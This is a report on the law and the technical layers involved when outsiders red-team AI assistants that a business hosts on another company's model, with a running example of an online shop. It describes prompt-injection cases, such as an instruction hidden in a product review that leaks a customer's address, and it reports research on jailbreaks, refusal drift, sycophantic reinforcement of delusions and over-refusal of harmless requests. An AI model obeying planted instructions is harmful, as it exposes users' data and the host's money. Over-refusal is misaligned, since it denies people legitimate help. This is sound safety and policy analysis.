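# Independent red-teaming of AI systems hosted by third parties, and who can permit it

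## What an AI instance is and why two parties may have to permit its testing

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail or produce harmful output in order to find its flaws. AI companies do this to their own models before release, and outside researchers do it too, whether at universities, at security firms or independently. But many people use a model through another organization's product, such as a bank's help desk, a school's homework tool or a shop's chat window. Each of these products runs an instance of an AI system, which is a particular running copy with the product's own settings, filters and connected tools. An outsider who wants to red-team an instance has to ask whether the developer's test results hold for that copy and who has the right to allow a new test.

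In a March 2024 comment to the US Copyright Office, HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with researchers who look for flaws in their systems, described the permission problem. In its example, an online shop licenses a generative AI system, meaning software that produces text, images or other content, and a researcher tests the shop's copy. The researcher may lack explicit permission from both the copyright holder and the shop, and may not know who the copyright holder is.

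The comment was part of a proceeding on Section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from it every three years, and HackerOne wanted one for AI research. The same situation came up a month later at the Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, a group that argues for legal protection of such research, told the Office that researchers need to test the programming interfaces of AI systems "as they are licensed in other places". He added that AI systems were spreading to more and more companies, some of them in unknown locations, and that no researcher could negotiate with every one.

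### The shop, the vendor and the cloud company

Suppose an online shop that sells cleaning products and garden tools wants an assistant to answer customers' questions, look up their orders and start refunds. The shop has no model of its own, so it licenses one from a vendor, the company that developed the model and claims the rights in it. It pays a cloud company, the inference provider, to run the model. "Inference" means running a finished model to get output. The shop is the host because it offers the assistant on its own website, under its own name, to customers who reach it through their shop accounts. The vendor's name doesn't appear on the site.

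Many vendors also run their own models, so the vendor and the inference provider are the same company. In this example they are separate companies, to show that a fault can lie with any of three businesses.

The researcher has an ordinary customer account. She accepted the shop's terms when she opened it, and she has no agreement with the vendor or the cloud company. The shop has agreed to the vendor's license and the cloud company's terms, and the researcher has probably read neither.

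### From the weights to the chat window

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to models already in use, divides a deployed system into a model layer, a system layer and a surface. A slightly finer division makes it easier to see who controls what.

The lowest layer of an AI instance is the model weights, a very large set of numbers that the vendor produced through training and that turn an input into an output. Safety training, which makes the model more likely to refuse certain requests, works by changing these numbers.

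Serving software loads the weights onto the cloud company's chips and handles incoming requests. The cloud company also chooses the precision, or how finely the computer stores each number. Lowering the precision, called quantization, makes the model cheaper to run and can change its output. The shop may not know which precision it is paying for. Of the seven inference providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

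Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check the customer's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the customer. Any of the three companies can add one. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud by default runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply to them.

The system prompt comes next. It contains instructions that the host or vendor places before the user's text, and the user usually never sees it. The shop's system prompt might instruct the model to discuss only products and orders and never to promise a delivery date. People in the field use "guardrail" for any measure meant to stop unwanted output, such as a filter, a system prompt or safety training, so a report that "the guardrail failed" doesn't establish whose guardrail it was.

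Retrieved documents are texts that the system looks up and adds to the model's input. Here they are product manuals, the returns policy and customer reviews. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as the order lookup and the refund form. Both matter to a tester because strangers write the reviews and refunds move real money.

The user interface is the chat window, including its login, limit on message length and rules about how much of the conversation to keep.

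When a customer types "can I use this with bleach?", the chat window attaches the customer's account and sends the message on. An input filter checks it, and the shop's software adds the system prompt and the product's manual. The cloud company's servers then run the model's weights on all of this, and an output filter checks the reply. If the answer is dangerous, the manual may be wrong, the system prompt may have crowded out a warning, or the weights may produce the same bad advice wherever they are used. The researcher sees only the chat window, so they may not be able to tell which of these is the cause.

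The layers also make it less clear who holds the copyright. At the US Copyright Office hearing, Kevin Li of the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about a researcher who uses prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions) to extract a copyrighted system prompt, and whether that prompt counts as part of the protected computer program. If it does, and the shop wrote it, the shop is a copyright holder as well as a host. Saying that the vendor owns the software and the shop owns the accounts is therefore a simplification, though a useful one.

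### Security flaws, harmful output and good faith

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined red-teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including harmful or discriminatory output. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023), an earlier filing in the same proceeding, quotes this definition.

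The law often covers a narrower set of flaws. Suppose the researcher hides an instruction in a product review, and the assistant then reveals the delivery address on a second account she set up for the test. That is a security flaw, because someone could use it to get private data. Now suppose she asks for the same refund under different names, and customers with foreign-sounding names get worse offers. The assistant is discriminating, but there has been no security breach. Dangerous advice about bleach is harder to classify. HackerOne argued that the existing copyright exemption for security research should already protect research on the safety of an AI system's users, which might include the bleach advice. It did not think the exemption would reliably protect research on bias, and asked for a new one that would.

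The US Department of Justice also recognized, in a letter that Geiger read out, that the security exemption might not be broad enough for research outside security. Steven Englund, a lawyer who opposed the new exemption on behalf of film, music, news and video-game associations, agreed that the old one presumably covers only security research. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against accessing computers without authorization. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

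HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The newer definition, in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, drops "solely" and covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Both require researchers to design the work to avoid harm to others and to use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Researchers who withhold findings until they are paid, or who copy the system to build a competing product, may fall outside the AI definition.

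The definition of good-faith AI research is a little circular, since it begins with "good-faith testing". Whether research qualifies depends mostly on the conditions on harm and on the use of the findings. These conditions partly reflect the older security version of the definition. The refund study easily fits "unintended outcome", but the researcher would still have to argue that exposing unequal refunds promotes safety.

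A shop cannot easily tell whether a red-teamer is acting in good faith. Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, told the US Copyright Office that a red-teamer who has not contacted the company in advance is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that a company's security staff would be remiss not to block one. Geiger did not object to the blocking. He wanted protection from copyright liability afterwards, which would still let a shop close every suspicious account it finds.

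### Why the vendor's testing need not cover the shop

The vendor's own testing does not replace the researcher's. Vendors test their models, and many publish the results, but this vendor tested its model with its own prompts and filters, or with none. It did not test the shop's system prompt, reviews or refund form, and two of the three flaws above depend on those.

Even for the weights alone, an outsider cannot tie the published results to the running copy. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine vendors that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request is the one behind those results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, though detailed, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers choose among dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not match the names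 to the dates. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had tested, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

These findings concern disclosure. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. A vendor may well keep good internal records of what it tested and what it serves, but the researcher at the shop can't see them, and often the shop can't either.

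Vendors' outside testing programs leave the same gap. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network, commissions the work and decides who gets it; some members may put in as little as five to ten hours a year, according to Johnson. Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers do only what is minimally necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists. Either program gives a researcher the vendor's agreement to some testing, but not the shop's, and the vendor may never have heard of the shop's refund form. The shop also can't simply rely on the vendor's assurances. Anthropic's terms, Johnson noted, expressly disclaim warranties on accuracy and security, among other things.

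### Two permissions from two bodies of law

The vendor's claim against the researcher comes from copyright law. The vendor holds rights in the software, and Section 1201 protects the technical locks around it. The host's claim comes from the contract she accepted with her account and from laws on unauthorized access to computers. Either party can waive its own claim without waiving the other's.

Both sides at the hearing accepted this. Englund said that the Copyright Office could not excuse researchers from breaches of terms of service, and Geiger answered that he was asking only for protection from liability under Section 1201. The Office granted no exemption, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office's view was that common AI research methods do not violate Section 1201.

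The same division limits voluntary promises. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects researchers from penalties if they keep to stated conditions, and HackerOne (2026) launched one for AI research that its customers can adopt. An adopter promises not to sue over good-faith AI research and to waive any of its terms that would interfere with it. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the shop adopts it, the researcher's account is safer, but the model still belongs to the vendor. The HackerOne text gives little support to an argument that the shop "controls" the assistant as a whole, because an adopter also declares that it cannot authorize research on "third-party AI systems" and that third parties are not bound. If only the vendor adopts the safe harbor, the researcher has the vendor's promise but can still lose her account.

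The cloud company may also have to permit the testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms. Such terms more clearly bind the shop, as the cloud company's customer, than a shopper who has never seen them. They could still limit what the shop can permit.

The difficulty remains even when the host invites the testing. Cohen described to the US Copyright Office a case in which a software developer hires HackerOne to test its product for bias and the testers find a flaw in the underlying large language model. The model's owner has not agreed to the testing, although the developer has. She said there had been some concern about whether testers should report such flaws at all.

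## How an instance comes to behave differently from the vendor's version

An online shop's assistant can behave differently from the version the vendor tested because of changes at any layer between the model's weights and the chat window. Often the shop wants these changes, as when it limits the assistant to products and orders, and customers still get the help they came for. Other differences come from cost-cutting or unannounced updates.

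Most experiments on this subject count how often a model refuses requests. This is an imperfect measure of safety, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. The better studies test both.

### One model name on several services

*Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study, examined nine vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and seven inference providers, including Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Groq. Its scorecard had 29 questions, such as whether a customer can lock in an exact model version and whether the vendor's list of changes mentions safety. The study used current documents, archived web pages to reconstruct the previous year, and ordinary responses from APIs (the interfaces through which one company's software calls another's). The vendors averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI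 highest at 23.

They also documented four ways in which services diverge while using the same model name:

- Lifecycle. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026. Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10, which is 143 days later and was still a future date when the study came out.
- Content filters. The example is Azure OpenAI's default filter, which OpenAI's own service lacks.
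- Quantization. Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not publish.
- Deprecation. Cohere retired a March 2024 version of its Command R model in September 2025. Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026, and neither company published a notice explaining the mismatch.

Abraham and Bucknall compared documents but did not test whether the instances gave different answers. The two retirement cases may involve no change in behavior, but a researcher who found a flaw in Bedrock's Claude 3 Haiku in May could no longer check for it on Anthropic's own service.

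Open-weight models, which any company can download and run, leave more room for differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences over the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that passes requests on to inference providers. AI Ping listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Li and colleagues matched models only by label and did not establish that the providers ran identical weights. They warn that a provider may have quantized or fine-tuned a model or added its own safety layer.

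For popular models, most prices were close to the vendor's own. Speed and reliability varied much more. Some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of calls and others on nearly 5%, though the study does not define "slow". Choosing a provider for each request, instead of always using the vendor's service, raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. For Qwen3-32B, which had cheaper providers, it cut the cost by 37.8%. Providers also differed in the maximum length of a conversation and the request formats they accepted. In a test of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's format for a given model and 3.6 supported Anthropic's.

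Several of the authors work for the company behind AI Ping, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters. The authors did not measure the quality or safety of the answers. A shop could reasonably consider most of these differences harmless.

### Model version and retirement date

When a vendor trains a new version, the shop may receive it without doing anything, because many services accept an alias, a general name that points to the current version. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, and that only two of the nine vendors they studied publish a central list matching aliases to dated versions. A shop that uses a dated name avoids these automatic changes but may be running an old model long after the vendor has moved its testing to a new one.

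A newer version of a model may be safer or less safe than its predecessor. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases of models that accept images as well as text. It reports that the updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that, on questions about protein design, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests than earlier Opus versions and was no better at catching risky ones.

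A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. When they retested the same API endpoint two months later, its behavior had completely reversed.

An outsider with API access may see a dated version name, but must trust the vendor that the name is accurate. A customer in the shop's chat window usually sees no version. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change of model by using statistical tests to compare outputs.

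### Quantization and serving software

Four-bit quantization rounds each of a model's weights to one of sixteen values, which makes the copy about a quarter of the original's size. The copy usually answers ordinary questions nearly as well, but its refusals are more easily disrupted. Whether a reply refuses or complies depends largely on its first few words, so if rounding changes one of those words, the copy can comply with a request the original would refuse, or the reverse.

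A company that checks its quantized copy of a model will probably check the quality of the answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this is enough, using 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, and a tenth came close. The largest drop was in a Llama 3.2 model with only one billion weights. The study included only eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, but they accounted for seven of the nine cases. Formats that kept five or more bits per weight changed refusals by less than three percentage points. The largest of the six models tested had about seven billion weights, far fewer than the models most companies sell access to.

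An instance can also refuse more often than the vendor's version. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance rate was not purely an improvement.

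Qwen2.5-3B got worse on a different test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant reply and let the model continue. An automated judge classified 18.0% of the original's continuations as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect by replacing the rounding errors with shuffled or random ones, whose effects averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behavior roughly in proportion, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not shift the behavior of either Llama or Qwen2.5. The shop therefore learns little about refusals when a provider publishes its precision, as Together AI does.

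Kaya's 8-bit copies complied about as often overall as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. So one prompt that succeeds on the shop's assistant and fails on the vendor's copy is weak evidence that the shop's version is less safe.

Providers can also compress the KV cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. Storing the cache at 8 bits changed these rates by less than two percentage points in each model shown. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4% at 2 bits, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 65.3% to 76.6% at 3 bits.

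Some large models are divided into parts called experts, only a few of which run for each token, and a provider can save money by running even fewer. In *SafeStart* (2026), going from eight experts to six made no difference on plainly worded harmful requests. With only two experts, one automated judge counted 30.3 points more harmful output and another counted 1.5 points more, so the effect of that setting is uncertain.

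All of these experiments used copies that the researchers could alter. They show that serving choices can change refusals in small and medium-sized models. It is unknown how often commercial providers use the damaging settings, and an outsider cannot tell a model's numerical precision from a chat window.

### Filters added by the cloud company

A filter is the clearest example of a deployment choice that makes an instance safer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment in which a filter called Jev checked each prompt before the model received it and, in doubtful cases, checked the reply too. Of 720 prompts from sets labeled harmful, the model answered 73.2% without the filter and 2.4% with it. The filter also caused some overcaution, since it, rather than the model, then produced most of the refusals of harmless prompts.

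Azure's default filter may well make a shop's assistant safer than the same model bought directly from OpenAI, though Abraham and Bucknall did not measure this. Microsoft describes the filter in its public documentation, so a shop can look up what it does.

Vendors also run filters, which complicates the comparison. In the main *RefusalBench* test, 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came more from Anthropic's service than from the weights. If they are right, the same weights served by another company might refuse much less, but nobody has yet shown this.

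An outsider can sometimes tell that a filter acted. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, separates refusals by the system, which return an error or nothing, from refusals by the model, which return written text. But Li and colleagues found that some inference providers report a failed request as a success with an empty reply. An empty reply can therefore mean either a blocked request or a broken server, and a shop may show the same stock apology for both.

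### The host's system prompt

A system prompt changes refusals much more in some models than in others. Weidener and colleagues put 36 protein-design questions to five models under several system prompts, five times each. A third of the questions concerned harmless human proteins, and the rest concerned proteins from dangerous microbes or toxins. The table gives the share of all questions that each model refused.

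| Model | No system prompt | Use professional judgment | User is a credentialed researcher | When in doubt, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

A strict three-sentence prompt raised Nova Pro's overall refusal rate from zero to 86.7%. At that rate, it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 attempts at harmless questions, so a company using such a prompt would also block many legitimate requests. The Claude models' refusal rates barely changed. Most of their refusals were marked as filtered content, which led Weidener and colleagues to conclude that a filter acts before the model does, regardless of the system prompt. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that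 the user was a credentialed researcher even raised its refusal rate on harmless questions, from 41.7% to 61.7%.

A weakness of these figures is that one of the three automated judges labeled many long answers as non-responses. The researchers had to narrow their definition of a refusal to correct for this.

Safety instructions can also make a model refuse more harmless requests or comply with more harmful ones. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a protective layer that adds about 2,000 characters to the system message. With it, Claude Haiku still complied with none of the harmful requests, but refused 61.5% of harmless multi-step tasks, up from 42.3%. On OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the layer raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.0% to 3.3%.

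Both experiments used prompts about safety or about who the user is. A shop's prompt mostly covers products, tone and delivery dates, and there is much less evidence on whether such ordinary instructions weaken refusals. If a customer extracts a version of the hidden prompt from the assistant, she can't be sure it is complete.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A shop might use a few hundred past customer conversations to teach the model its tone and returns policy. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, including those that the vendor's safety training adjusted, and it tends to make a model less safe even when every example is harmless.

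*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers gave a Llama 3.1 model safety training of their own, after which it complied with none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and it complied with 67% of the harmful requests. Using 5,000 examples instead raised this only to 68%. A vendor's safety training may be more robust than training done for an experiment, so fine-tuning would not necessarily weaken a commercial model this much.

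Vendors' own models have also weakened, though less dramatically. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose examples made both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 give more harmful answers on average. Training Llama 2 on grade-school math problems was enough to compromise its safety. Another team looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage and identified those containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

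*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model, while the platform's external controls, such as filters, can remain in place. A fine-tuned model behind a cloud company's default filter may still block many harmful requests that the model alone would answer.

Fine-tuning is very hard to detect from outside. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant knows it has done so, but customers see only that the assistant writes in the shop's style, which a system prompt could also achieve.

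### Connected documents and tools

Engineers call the assistant's use of manuals, policies and reviews retrieval-augmented generation. Companies use it because it can make answers more accurate and current, but it can also make a model less safe.

Even safe documents can make a model's answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. In some of these cases, the model used harmless information from a document for a harmful purpose.

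To try to separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions and controlled which Wikipedia articles accompanied them. All five models gave unsafe replies most often when an article contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, gave the correct harmful answer to 15.9% of the questions without an article and to 82.9% with an article containing the answer.

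When the articles covered the same subject but lacked the answer, Qwen became less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while the other three models stayed about as safe as before or became safer. All five were safest with random harmless articles. Indira Saravanan and Fraser caution against crediting this to good safeguards, since a model may decline only because it can't find the answer in the documents.

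These results suggest that the danger depends on what the shop sells. Manuals about garden chairs should add little, but manuals and safety sheets that explain which cleaning products react with each other could supply the details that the model would otherwise have withheld or not known.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models with access to retrieval refused less often. In some tests, they refused about as rarely as versions whose refusals the researchers had deliberately removed. Adding safety instructions restored only some of the refusals, so a stronger system prompt may not fully fix the problem.

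Retrieved documents can also carry hidden instructions, like the one planted in the product review. In *Enmo Safety*, such attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against Claude Haiku and 18.0% against GPT-5.3-Codex without added protection, and 0.0% and 10.0% with the protective layer. A successful attack does more harm if the model can also issue refunds.

An outside researcher can see part of this layer. The assistant may cite a manual or display an order, and she can read the shop's public reviews herself. But she can't see the whole collection or which passages the assistant retrieved for a particular answer.

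### Comparisons of whole products

Outsiders can rarely switch a deployed product's layers on and off one at a time, so some researchers compare whole products. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat interfaces and the vendors' APIs (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*). Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API across seven systems and nine benchmarks.

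The differences on social behavior were sometimes much larger. One benchmark presents a personal conflict twice, once with the user in the right and once in the wrong, and counts how often the model sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this in the chat interface than through the API. But GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the chat interface on questions that test for social bias, scoring 93.9% there and 91.5% through the API.

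Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat products by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. For the five models with such prompts, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably close it either. They could not confirm that the chat product and the API ran the same weights, so some of the gap may come from different model versions. Either way, a researcher who uses the vendor's API with the shop's leaked system prompt may get a poor copy of the shop's assistant, which is a good reason to test the instance itself.

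The chat interface can be safer or less safe than the API. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o flattered the user, or escalated or reinforced delusions, nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 did this more in the chat interface, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation described both API endpoints as versions meant for evaluating the chat models.

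Speaking to a model instead of typing may change its response. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same account of a quarrel that ended in an injury. In the text interface, every reply told the user to get medical care. In the voice interface, Claude and Gemini did so in 25 of 30 replies, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. Through the API, all of the replies recommended medical care, but none asked whether the user was safe. The researchers used only one scenario, and the API and the interfaces ran different model endpoints, so the interface alone may not explain the differences between API and interface replies.

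All of these products belong to the vendors, and direct comparisons are even scarcer for businesses that, like the shop, build on someone else's model. Kirgis and colleagues mention a 2025 audit that comes close, in which Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke compared Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with a replica they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The audit tested for worse service to speakers of some dialects, a problem closer to the unequal refunds than to the dangerous advice about bleach.

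## What US copyright law requires when a researcher tests someone else's instance

The researcher has to test the shop's assistant where it runs, on software that belongs to other companies. Section 1201 could make this illegal if she breaks a technical lock to do it. But in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (October 2024), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the office, concluded that the law probably doesn't apply to most of the methods AI researchers had described to her. She recommended against an exemption for AI research, largely because the researchers didn't seem to need one.

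### What counts as breaking a lock

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Digital technology had made it easy to produce near-perfect copies of films, music and software in huge numbers, and copyright owners were using technical locks to prevent this. Section 1201 forbids breaking such a lock, even if the person who breaks it then uses the work lawfully. A vendor who accuses the researcher of violating it has to establish three things:

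1. There is a copyrighted work behind the lock, such as a computer program.
2. The lock, which lawyers call a technological protection measure, "effectively controls access" to that work. By the statute's definition, this means that in normal operation a user needs "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Typing a password is the standard example.
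3. The researcher circumvented the lock. This covers descrambling and decrypting, and also any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the lock, if she did it "without the authority of the copyright owner".

An act is therefore circumvention only if the copyright owner hasn't permitted it. If the vendor agrees to the test, the researcher isn't circumventing the vendor's locks, whatever technique she uses. But the vendor can give permission only for its own work, and the shop may own the copyright in the chat software around the model.

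Some exemptions from Section 1201 are permanent, including those for encryption research and nonprofit libraries, while others last three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round, explains how people get the three-year exemptions. Anyone may petition. The Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on information policy, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Petitioners must show that the ban on circumvention hinders their lawful use of a class of works, or probably will within three years. The Librarian also considers the effects on research, criticism and the market for the works, among other things.

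A three-year exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately forbids supplying other people with the means to circumvent, and neither the Register nor the Librarian can make exceptions to that ban. So a red-teamer with an exemption might still not be free to share her tools. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), its advice to the Copyright Office, NTIA warned that most people can use an exemption only if somebody helps them.

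### The security exemption and the computer operator's permission

One of the three-year exemptions already allows circumvention for good-faith security research on computer programs. It applies if the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or if the owner or operator of the computer has authorized the work.

A researcher who buys a voice assistant and gets past the lock on its software at home meets the first condition and doesn't need the manufacturer's consent under Section 1201. But the shop's assistant runs on servers she hasn't acquired, so she needs authorization from whoever owns or operates them.

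One test can therefore involve two permissions under copyright law alone. Suppose the researcher wants to get past a real lock on the vendor's software, such as the login to a page where engineers adjust the assistant. If the vendor agrees, she isn't circumventing its lock. If only the operator of the computer agrees, the exemption can still protect her, provided she is looking for security flaws. If neither agrees, she has no protection. But if she is studying unequal refunds instead, the operator's agreement probably won't help her against the vendor, because bias research may fall outside the exemption.

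The operator in this example could be the shop, which runs the chat window, or the cloud company, whose servers run the model. If the lock protects those servers, the shop's authorization may not be enough.

### The request for an AI research exemption

The request that Perlmutter turned down began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss filed a short petition for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Weiss didn't propose wording for the regulation or take part in the hearings. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy took up his idea and expanded it to cover other harmful output, such as sexual images and copied material.

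The Council's proposed wording covered computer programs on any device, computer or network "on which an AI system operates", for good-faith research into AI "alignment". The Council later replaced "alignment" with "trustworthiness", which a group of academic researchers had recommended as the more common and broader term. The proposal also kept the security exemption's condition that the researcher have either a lawfully acquired device or authorization from the computer's owner or operator.

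The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. Senator Mark Warner did the same in May. NTIA also supported an exemption, on somewhat different terms.

The opponents were ACT | The App Association, the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and the coalition of media associations that Steven Englund represented. They all thought the request was far too broad. ACT feared damage to "all software markets". The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might also allow people to bypass the copy protection on films. ACT and Englund's coalition also argued that legislators and regulators were still working out rules for AI, and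 that a copyright proceeding was the wrong place to make them.

The most damaging objection, made by Englund's coalition, was that nobody had named the measures protecting generative AI models or explained how researchers would circumvent them. In the opponents' view, the obstacle for researchers was the companies' terms of use, over which the Copyright Office has no power.

The supporters replied with three examples: accounts that a company can suspend, limits on how many requests a user can send, and guardrails. They added that some researchers had held back because they feared losing their accounts or being sued.

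### Testing with the operator's consent, and without it

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to programs that form part of a generative AI system, because an exemption for every program on a computer "on which an AI system operates" would cover programs that had nothing to do with AI. She also limited it to hosted services, which people use over the internet without having the software themselves, because all of the supporters' difficulties concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The supporters had cited research on open models too, but nobody had obstructed it. Independent researchers favored Meta's models because they could download the weights and didn't need an account that Meta could close.

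She did accept the broad purpose. In one study that the supporters cited, researchers used much the same technique to seek forbidden output in 13 categories, from hate speech to financial advice, so it made little sense to treat each kind of harm separately.

The condition that the operator authorize the research was a bigger problem. The supporters had asked for an exemption that applied when the operator agreed, but their evidence was about operators who did not. Perlmutter wrote that an exemption would be unnecessary when the company running a hosted service authorizes the research.

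That is convincing when a single company owns the model and runs the service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but less so for the online shop, where the operator and the copyright owner are different companies. HackerOne had raised this situation in its comment on instances. Perlmutter replied in footnote 568 that HackerOne had mentioned instances only briefly and without evidence, and that it wasn't clear researchers would generally have the instance owner's permission. She also thought HackerOne was really worried about the "inverse situation", in which the copyright owner has joined a research program or offers rewards for finding bias, but the businesses running instances have done neither. An exemption from Section 1201 would do little there, since the copyright owner has already agreed.

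The footnote does not discuss Ilona Cohen's example from the hearing, in which the operator has agreed to the testing but the model's owner has not. An exemption that depended on the operator's agreement would help those testers only if their methods counted as circumvention, and Perlmutter thought they probably didn't.

NTIA proposed dropping the condition, so that researchers would need neither a lawfully acquired device nor the operator's authorization. Perlmutter called this "a dramatic expansion" of earlier exemptions. She didn't have to decide on it, but said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers. She would have to consider the risk of abuse and computing costs. If researchers send very large numbers of prompts, someone else pays to run the model, and companies might then offer fewer free or cheap services.

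This is a reasonable worry for the shop, because it pays the cloud company to answer customers and would pay for the researcher's prompts too. The worry is much less reasonable for a test of a few dozen messages than for a program that sends thousands.

### Whether a customer reaches the model at all

Section 1201 applies only if a technological measure controls access to a copyrighted work. For a chat window, it is not straightforward to identify the copyrighted work or to show that the measure controls access to it.

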